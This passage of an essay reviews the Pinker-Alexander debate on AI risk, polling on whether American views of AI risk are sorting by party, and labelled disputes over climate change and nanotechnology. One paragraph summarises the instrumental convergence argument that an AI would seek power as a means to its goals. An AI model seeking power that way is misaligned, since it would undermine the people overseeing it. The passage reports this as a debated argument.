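The comparison between models is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it looks. Developers have improved nearly everything about AI since GPT-2, and any two abilities that both rise over time will be correlated even if they are unrelated. But Alexander's argument doesn't really depend on a single ability, because AI that surpassed people at each task separately would be just as worrying. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer this way, because high test scores can't show how quickly a superintelligence could learn things that nobody has yet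 observed. A related objection is that each further gain in intelligence may achieve less than the one before. An article on such diminishing returns prompted an email discussion between Hanania and Pinker, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

Some claims were about both the opponent and AI. Alexander listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much. In 2022, for example, Marcus had observed that language models couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there, and Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't solve such problems. GPT-4 solved them easily. The list is embarrassing for Pinker, but it is also evidence about AI, because a theory of intelligence that repeatedly leads to wrong predictions is probably missing something. Alexander also said that Pinker was "just being stubborn,"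 which adds nothing to that evidence.

Pinker's remarks about ambition are similarly mixed. In a 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Part of this is a claim about AI, that being intelligent doesn't make something want power. But the phrase also suggests that people who worry about AI are imagining machines with the urges of aggressive men, which may be part of what Alexander meant when he complained that Pinker attributed these people's fear to their sex.

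Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a post about the 2022 debate, thought that Pinker had missed the opposing argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI would seek power as a means to its other goals, whether or not it enjoyed having power. One commenter was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker was unfamiliar with the idea, and another called it "a real shame". These remarks are about Pinker, but the commenters also named the argument they thought he had missed, so he could reply to it. The question was still being discussed four years later, when Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, asked whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

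Each man also used ridicule where he could have given a reason. Alexander wrote that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's own words aloud on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after every sentence. Pinker used the phrase as the heading for the first part of his November essay, which he opened with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*. He remarked that Alexander apparently thinks human extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was six weeks away. The scenario does sound incredible, but the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, and 2027 is the year when the forecast has AI overtaking people.

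*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points in Rand's voice, gives Pinker a point for the phrase "moods with decimal points" and Alexander a point for defending calculation. The phrase is a fair criticism of precise-looking odds, but it isn't a reason to think the true risk is low, since odds based on a mood can be too low as well as too high.

Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander agree on policy more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. Pinker had even written that he shared Alexander's commitment to effective altruism and rationality, at least "in their original, lower-case versions." Someone who knew only that one was a doomer and the other an anti-doomer would probably have guessed wrong about all of this.

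The format seems to have helped keep the exchange on the arguments. Pinker's letter set out four, and Alexander quoted them and promised to address them in order before "directly impugning" Pinker's honour, which made it hard to skip straight to the insults. Pinker had also suggested that any bet between them should be on checkable predictions, not on which speaker an audience preferred. Alexander's strongest evidence against him, the problems that language models have learned to solve since 2022, can be checked in this way.

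## When disagreement about AI risk becomes group identity

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander could each have conceded a point about AI with some embarrassment. Once an opinion marks people as members of a group, conceding a point can also look disloyal, which gives them a reason unrelated to AI to keep the opinion. Many Americans already treat views on climate change this way. The evidence on whether views on AI risk are also becoming a mark of group membership comes from experiments on party loyalty and from opinion polls, mostly American.

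### Sorting and affective polarization

Sorting occurs when people's opinions on an issue come to line up with their party or group. It can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. Suppose that 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans worry about AI. If 20 more Democrats start worrying and 20 Republicans stop, the figures become 70 and 30. Half of the 200 people are still worried, but party now helps predict which ones. The same figures would result if nobody changed their mind about AI and 20 worried Republicans swapped parties with 20 unworried Democrats. A widening gap in a poll doesn't show whether people changed their views or switched parties.

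Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 35 has a score of 40. If the same person later lowers the Republican rating to 15, the score rises to 60, even if their opinions on taxes, abortion and AI haven't changed. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that the American average rose from about 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020.

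How hostile two groups are to each other does not always depend on how much they disagree. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration disagreed enormously about extinction risk but worked together for eight weeks. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety support many of the same regulations, but their public exchanges have often been bitter.

### Party cues

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a position, used as a guide to one's own opinion. Following cues can be sensible, since someone with no time to read a bill on AI audits may do reasonably well by copying the position of a party whose values they share. It becomes a problem if they would copy that position whatever the bill contained.

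In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students that one party in Congress supported the programme and the other opposed it, they sided with their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered. They denied that the party had influenced them, but expected it to influence other people, especially their opponents.

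Students judging an invented policy might be unusually easy to sway. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, used a real politician instead. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on issues such as the minimum wage, so Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some people that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Many Republicans moved in whichever direction they were told Trump had taken. The most likely to do so were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and even self-described conservatives.

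In some experiments, party loyalty doesn't override everything else. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock gave people more detail about a policy than voters normally have, and found that the detail affected their attitudes at least as much as learning their party's position did. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) showed 4,531 Americans arguments against the stated positions of Trump or Joe Biden, across 24 issues. Learning the leader's position often moved his supporters more than the arguments did, but it didn't make the arguments any less effective. On this evidence, a Republican who hears that Trump opposes an AI audit and then reads a good case for one will probably be influenced by both.

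Stephen Nicholson (2012) found that endorsements by John McCain, Barack Obama and George W. Bush did little to persuade members of the leader's own party but pushed members of the opposing party away. This conflicts with Barber and Pope's result for Republicans, and the difference may come from Trump, the issues or the years between the studies. If Nicholson's finding holds for AI, a president who campaigns for the technology could make his opponents more afraid of it without making his supporters less afraid.

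Nobody seems to have published an experiment that attaches party cues to AI policy. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could describe mandatory outside audits of the most advanced models to participants, and tell a third of them that Trump supports the audits, a third that Democratic leaders do, and the rest neither. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect within one party, they would need about 1,600 members of that party in each group, which is more people than most national polls interview in total.

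### Identity-protective cognition

People learn from a party cue what their side thinks. They may then accept or reject evidence according to whether its conclusion fits their group's position, which is called identity-protective cognition. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who developed the idea, argues that this can be reasonable for each individual. One voter's mistaken opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but an opinion that the voter's group rejects can lose that voter friends. The same is true of opinions about AI risk for almost everyone who doesn't work in a laboratory or a government.

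Kahan and colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by asking 1,111 Americans to interpret a small table. In one version, the table showed results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream were therefore less likely to improve (75%, compared with 84% of those who didn't), but someone who compared only 223 with 107 could easily conclude that the cream works.

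In another version, the same numbers showed whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. People found the right answer more often when it suited their politics. The gap between liberals and conservatives was largest among the people who were best at mathematics, which suggested that these people used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

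The second finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The first finding could also be explained without group loyalty. Someone who has already seen good evidence that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to check a surprising table more carefully, whatever their friends think. Experiments of this kind can't easily distinguish loyalty to a group from trust in one's existing beliefs.

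This makes it risky to explain an opponent's view of AI as a way of protecting their group identity. If Kahan's original result were right, the most able people on each side would be the most biased. That is convenient to believe about a clever opponent, but it would apply equally to the person saying it.

### Signs of an identity dispute

One sign that group identity has taken over is that people change their opinions when their leaders do. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were in the middle of a five-wave survey of Danish voters when political parties suddenly changed their positions on two welfare issues. Those parties' supporters quickly changed their opinions too, even when it meant abandoning their earlier views. A reversal is a better test than ordinary agreement because people usually choose leaders they already agree with. The test is still imperfect, since leaders and their supporters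 may both be responding to the same news.

Trump's shifts on AI offer several chances to check whether Republicans' views follow his. In May 2026, his officials considered reviewing new models. In September he called fear of AI a hoax, and about two weeks later he announced that several leading developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. If Republicans were following him closely, their support for audits should have fallen and then recovered. Testing this would require asking the same people the same question at each stage.

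Another sign of group identity is that people's views on unrelated questions correlate. For example, a person's view on whether AI could escape human control might predict their view on abortion, though the two have no obvious reason in common. A correlation is less telling when one reason could explain both views, as when someone who distrusts large companies worries about AI and wants to break up Google. The White House memo that tied Dario Amodei's movement to abortion, veganism and shrimp was an attempt to connect unrelated views.

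Another bad sign is when dislike of opponents grows faster than the difference in views. Suppose worried and unworried people's average estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by 15 percentage points one year and 16 the next, while the average gap between how warmly people feel toward their own side and toward the other rises from 10 points to 40. Their disagreement about AI can't account for that rise. Researchers have to measure both gaps to detect this, but pollsters have mostly asked people for their opinions about AI and not how they feel about those who disagree.

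### Polls before September 2026

The longest-running question about extinction comes from YouGov, a polling company that surveys members of its own online panel. It asks how worried people are that AI could cause the extinction of humanity. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% among 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It was 45% in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026, so the total had barely changed over three years of rapid progress in AI.

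Democrats and Republicans also had similar levels of concern. In that last survey, YouGov (2026) found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. Only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans answered, so after allowing for weighting, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points, and the four-point gap is not evidence of a difference. Independents were the least concerned, which is hard to explain if party loyalty was raising concern in one party and lowering it in the other.

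The wording of the question greatly affects the totals. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on another YouGov survey, gives much higher figures from August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. It is easier to believe that something could happen than to be concerned that it will. Even "concerned" is ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction is terrible but very unlikely could reasonably answer either way. Comparisons over time are therefore reliable only when the question stays the same.

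Questions about AI in general show a similar lack of division. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2021, when Pew's series began, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share reached 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 people. In the June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier years, but their share had fallen by nine points since 2023 while the Democrats' share rose. The 2025 figures alone don't show that the parties were moving in opposite directions.

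Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries about AI in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern. Together, the personal characteristics in its model explained only 8% of the variation. Conservatives were slightly less worried than others about inequality and discrimination, but we would expect roughly that difference from the parties' older disagreements, even if nobody had joined a side on AI.

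The parties already differed much more about what the government was doing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little, rising to 80% and 58% in June and July. The gap exceeded 20 points months before the September campaign against effective altruism, and it narrowed slightly as Republicans became more dissatisfied.

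Annenberg's figures on data centres are stronger evidence that Republicans don't simply take their opinions from Trump, who has consistently supported building the centres. Between the same two surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Over 90% of the people in the summer survey had also taken part in the spring one, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the rise. People may care more about their electricity bills and surroundings than about the president's opinion. Extinction is further from daily experience, so leaders may have more influence on opinions about it.

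### The gap between liberals and conservatives

Sorting over extinction risk is clearest when people are compared by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, and the rise among liberals accounts for 19 of those 20 points.

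This change is probably more than chance. If each survey had included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, sampling error could have produced a change of up to about 15 points. But there are only two surveys, three years apart, and the change could have come at any time between them. The 2026 figures seem to date from about September, so people may have answered before or after officials turned against effective altruists in the middle of that month.

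The four-point party gap in early April suggests that much of the change was recent. It isn't proof, because both parties contain moderates, so Democrats and Republicans often disagree less than liberals and conservatives do.

The views of liberals and conservatives also overlap a lot despite the 17-point gap. If the two groups are equal in size, the gap amounts to a correlation of 0.17 between ideology and concern, so ideology accounts for about 3% of the variation in concern. Guessing that every liberal is concerned and every conservative is not would be right 58.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for guessing that everyone is concerned. Being a liberal is still a much weaker predictor of a person's view of extinction risk than being an AI safety researcher.

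### September and October 2026

*Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, immediately after Trump's remarks about a hoax. When asked whether they put safety or innovation first in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. The two parties were far apart on Trump himself, but Republicans' support for him did not always extend to his AI policy. While 77% of Republicans approved of his work in general, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and another 42% were unsure.

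A few days later, from 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much larger gap between the parties. In that survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were "very serious". A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), gives party figures from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

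| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | −3 | WIOD |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 | YouGov |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
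| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| To 5 October 2026 | Want stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 | 商傳媒 |
| To 5 October 2026 | Want limits on building data centres | 69% | 43% | 26 | 商傳媒 |

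The parties mostly agree on priorities, differ more over government, and differ most over Trump. The exception is the YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, which found a gap over the danger itself. The strict wording, "very serious", may have exaggerated that gap, though a strict threshold does not always produce a large one. When YouGov asked about extinction in April, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who were "very concerned" differed by only three points.

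A broader subject may be part of the reason, since "AI's risks" can include pollution and unemployment, on which the parties were already divided. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 9 points on privacy, where neither party has a distinctive position. Without an earlier poll that used the September wording, nobody can say how much of the 24 points was new.

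Worry about AI is still the majority view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Supporters of both parties were concerned, and few people thought either party was better at handling the issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

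Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's 45% in April, but the gap doesn't show that fear rose, because the two polls worded their questions differently. In 2023, a similar difference in wording separated YouGov's own results by about 30 points.

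Most people also don't seem to care enough about AI for it to be central to their political identity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI among their top two issues. But people who rarely think about a subject also have little invested in their opinion, which should make that opinion easier for a party to change.

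### Other explanations for the gap

The polls show that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about extinction, but not that factional labels contributed to the change. No pollster recorded how often people had heard "doomer" or "effective altruist", and in 2025 hardly any Americans could say what the second term meant. It is also unclear why an insult aimed at people who worry about AI would make liberals more worried, unless they were reacting against the people using it.

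Dislike of the president could have produced that reaction even without labels. In the September poll of likely voters, 95% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's overall performance, and by then he was the best-known defender of the AI industry. Nicholson's experiments suggest that Trump's support for AI would push his opponents away from it and leave his supporters' views unchanged. YouGov's figures fit that pattern, with a large change among liberals and almost none among conservatives. However, this explanation was fitted to the pattern after the fact. To support it, a poll would have to show that liberals' concern rose only after Trump began supporting AI.

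Dislike of AI companies is another possible explanation. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In May, CBS News (2026) had found that 78% thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to increase the companies' own power. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September poll in which nearly three in four thought technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. Distrust this widespread must include many Republicans, so it could explain the gap between the two sides only if it had grown faster among liberals. That could have happened as technology executives became closer to Trump, but these overall figures can't show whether it did.

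Some of the disagreement over AI policy is about consequences and would exist without any parties. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead of China. Someone can fear extinction and still oppose a slowdown because they think a Chinese lead would be worse. This helps explain why the parties differ over regulation, but not why liberals became more afraid of extinction.

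Liberals and conservatives may also have followed different news. In the summer, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans told Annenberg that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Or the membership of the groups may have changed. Someone who called themselves a moderate in 2023 and a liberal in 2026 would move the liberal average without changing their mind about AI.

The flat trend among conservatives is as ambiguous as the rise among liberals. If the year's events would have raised concern by 19 points in both groups, but attacks on "doomers" cancelled the increase among conservatives, then the labels had a large effect on conservatives. If the events instead persuaded nobody and liberals were reacting to Trump, the labels had no effect. In both cases, concern would end at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives.

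Researchers could tell these explanations apart by surveying the same people about extinction every month and recording what they had heard. If conservatives who had often seen attacks on effective altruists became less worried than similar conservatives who had not, labels would be a more believable cause. Even then, conservatives who were already losing interest in AI risk might have sought out the attacks. An experiment that assigned the labels at random would avoid that problem.

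### Coalitions across parties and factions

If AI risk had become a settled mark of party identity, prominent people would face serious backlash for siding with the other party on it. Some still do so without much difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, have both called for the federal government to act on AI. They agree on little else, but both have long attacked wealthy elites, which partly explains why they both distrust AI companies.

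In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement was short and named no law or agency, which made it easier for people with different politics to agree. To support a bill, they would have had to decide who should enforce the ban, and some of them would probably have dropped out.

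The November 2026 statement on Anthropic also drew signers from opposing AI factions. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Pinker, who thinks most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

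The signers didn't need to agree about extinction. A safety researcher might think Anthropic is doing something terribly dangerous, and an accelerationist might think the company exaggerates the danger to win favourable regulation. Both can believe that it doesn't live up to its reputation. Their agreement counts against the idea that each faction supports whatever its opponents oppose. It also shows that a shared target can unite people whose reasons contradict each other, which is how some political identities begin. "Opponents of the AI companies" could become a label that covers both Sanders and Bannon.

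Lists of famous names can make such alliances look more common than they are. Suppose party affiliation correctly predicted the opinions on AI of 90% of prominent Americans. Out of 1,000 of them, 100 would still hold the opinion associated with the other party, and an organiser would need only a dozen of those to produce a strikingly bipartisan statement. Polls are better evidence that the public has not divided completely along party lines. 61% of Republican voters want stricter regulation of AI, even though a Republican president has resisted it.

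## What labels did in earlier scientific disputes

Americans' views on AI risk have only recently begun to line up with their politics, so it is too early to know how labels will affect that dispute in the long run. Opponents also labeled each other in the disputes over climate change, nanotechnology and sociobiology, which are old enough to show what became of the people who were labeled and of their arguments.

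### Climate change

One of the earliest labels in the climate dispute was "greenhouse sceptics", which Nerlich (2015), in *Climate scepticism in Australia*, traces to the Australian media. Many people who doubt mainstream climate science still call themselves skeptics. Their opponents often prefer "denier", which offends the doubters partly because it recalls Holocaust denial. The columnist Ellen Goodman made that comparison openly in 2007. The doubters in turn call climate scientists and campaigners "alarmists". The Conversation's *Deniers vs alarmists its time to lose the climate debate labels* mentions harsher language, from politicians who railed against "flat-earth climate sceptics" to a proposal to call anyone who says "denier" a "global warming Nazi".

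"Denier", like "doomer", covers several claims. In 2004 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf distinguished people who doubt that the planet is warming, people who accept the warming but doubt that humans cause it, and people who think it will do little harm. Temperature records rebut the first claim. The evidence against blaming the sun is that the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. Neither finding does much to show how harmful the warming will be, since that is partly a question of economics.

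In *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* (2015), Howarth and Sharman reviewed the academic literature on labels such as "skeptic" and "alarmist". They argue that these labels both reflect and contribute to antagonism in the debate. They also criticise fellow academics for putting more effort into categorising people than into finding out why they hold their opinions. Howarth told Energy Live News (*Climate change labels confuse the debate*, 2015) that the debate looks more polarised than it is because there are no labels for people in the middle of the spectrum or those who stay out of the debate.

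That last point is convincing and applies equally to AI. The claim that labels cause antagonism is harder to establish from a literature review, because people who already dislike each other would use insulting labels anyway. Howarth and Sharman's advice to drop the labels would probably help two scientists who disagree about clouds, but it would help less with an organised campaign to mislead the public, which reporters need some way to name.

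The name of the problem itself can also affect what people say about it. In spring 2009, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz gave 2,267 Americans one of two descriptions of the problem and asked whether they thought it was happening (*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, 2011). Some read that the world's temperature may have been "going up", a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The others read that it may have been "changing", a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". The table gives the percentage who at least leaned towards thinking it was happening.

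| Group | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0 | 60.2 | 16.2 |
| Democrats | 86.9 | 86.4 | −0.5 |
| Independents | 69.5 | 74.0 | 4.5 |
| Others | 68.3 | 77.1 | 8.8 |
| Everyone | 67.7 | 74.0 | 6.3 |

Of the four groups, only Republicans showed a difference too large to be easily due to chance. The gap between the parties was 43 points with the "global warming" wording and 26 with "climate change". Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to refute "global warming" but not "climate change", and that "global warming" more strongly implies that humans are responsible. They also searched the websites of 26 think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages, and ten of the 14 liberal ones used "climate change" on more. Each side may have chosen the term that helped its case. If so, the conservatives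 were ignoring the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who advised the party in 2002 to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening.

But the experiment changed the claim as well as the name. Someone who thought that temperatures had fluctuated without rising could honestly say yes to "changing" and no to "going up". Schuldt and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms refer to different things, but they doubt that this explains the result, because better-educated people, who are more likely to know the technical distinction, reacted to the wording no differently from others. However, people don't need much education to notice the difference between "going up" and "changing", so some of the 16 points may come from the change in the claim rather than the change in name. The sample was also unrepresentative of the country, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

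Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Schuldt ran a similar comparison with other colleagues in 2012, and "global warming" again lowered belief among Republicans but not Democrats. Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick (2011) instead asked Americans how serious the problem was. Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious and Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious, so the sample as a whole rated them equally. In a similar experiment across 31 European countries, the name made no difference. The effect therefore seems to depend on the question asked and the country's politics.

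Even the wording that Republicans found easier to accept left a gap of 26 points, which must have other causes. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans thought so. The parties' leaders had also moved further apart over those years. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found many more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republicans who doubted the science. They concluded that Republican voters had partly reacted against the Democrats. This resembles Nicholson's finding that a leader's endorsement can turn the other party's voters against a proposal.

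Industry also spent heavily to influence opinion. A 1998 plan from the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, said victory would come when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. Labels probably mattered less than leaders and money. "Denier" seems to have become common in the press only in the mid-2000s, when the parties were already diverging. The label may then have helped keep them apart by making people who changed their minds look as if they had switched sides, but no study has separated that effect from those of leaders and money.

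The climate dispute hurt prominent people on both sides, although most kept their careers. After hackers published climate scientists' emails in 2009, critics accused Michael Mann, who had reconstructed past temperatures, of fraud. Several inquiries found no evidence of it. Virginia's attorney general still demanded years of Mann's records from his former university, and the state's supreme court blocked the demand in 2012. On the other side, Judith Curry, a climatologist whom many colleagues regarded as a denier, gave up a tenured post at Georgia Tech in 2017 and blamed the politics of the field.

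Scientists still examined the climate skeptics' best arguments. Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville had measured temperatures in the lower atmosphere by satellite, and for years their results showed much less warming than thermometers on the ground. In 2005 another team found an error in how Spencer and Christy adjusted for the satellites' drift, which had gradually changed the time of day of the readings. The two accepted the finding, and fixing the error raised their warming trend by about 40%. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who distrusted the ground records, reanalysed them with funding partly from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and almost entirely caused by humans.

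The political dispute over whether humans are warming the planet continues with much the same labels, although the scientific dispute has ended. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called the human influence "unequivocal".

### Nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about "molecular assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by moving reactive molecules into exactly the right positions. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, read the book with enthusiasm and credited it with starting his own work on nanotechnology. But by 2001 he was arguing that assemblers were impossible.

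Other scientists and the industry supplied most of the labels. According to *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003), most specialists in the field considered Drexler's vision "science fiction". Mark Modzelewski, who led the NanoBusiness Alliance industry group, mocked "Drexlerians" and "denizens of their mom's basements". Modzelewski also likened a law professor's defence of Drexler to the hallucinations of a drunk, according to an early 2004 article in The New Atlantis, a magazine that took Drexler's side.

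The argument between Drexler and Smalley had technical content, unlike most of this name-calling. Baum (2003) introduced their letters for *Chemical & Engineering News* in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

1. Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them.
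2. Drexler replied that assemblers would not have fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, they would position whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place.
3. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, where nobody could make silicon or steel. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had never found.
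4. Drexler explained that he had in mind something more like a factory, with computers and conveyors. Moving molecules mechanically would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet.
5. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

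Drexler and Smalley each made the other be more specific. But Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work, and suggested that Smalley was trying to calm the public to protect research funding. Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he lived in a "pretend world" and that "you and people around you have scared our children."

*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange as boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, with both men and the magazine trying to define nanotechnology. It calls such publications "para-scientific media" because they are closely tied to scientific journals but also address investors, officials and other outsiders. By presenting the subject as "point–counterpoint", the magazine reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions. That format left out the view that simple assemblers might work in a century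 but self-copying ones would not. The guides to AI's "doomers and boosters" have the same drawback.

Drexler lost the argument over the word "nanotechnology". By 2003 scientists and companies were using it for ordinary work on very small materials, such as stain-resistant fabric, so he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused a "funding coalition" of narrowing the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude the idea that had inspired the term. Congress had considered ordering a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the law it passed in late 2003 called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to guide them. Chemists were already doing this. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to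 remove the original study.

In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) regards nanotechnology as more of a political project than a new scientific field. If he is right, controlling the name was especially valuable because the name attracted funding. But Jones also disputes the story that chemists hijacked Drexler's field. Commenting on a later article in The New Atlantis, he pointed out that most nanotechnology research was taking place outside the United States, where the quarrel hardly mattered.

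Drexler's argument did get a hearing in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report was supposed to cover only self-assembly, but its committee chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. The committee noted that a practical system would need very few errors, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. By Drexler's account, it found that his analysis relied on accepted science, but thought that only experiments could settle the question and that such experiments deserved support. As of late 2009, no federal research money had gone to these experiments.

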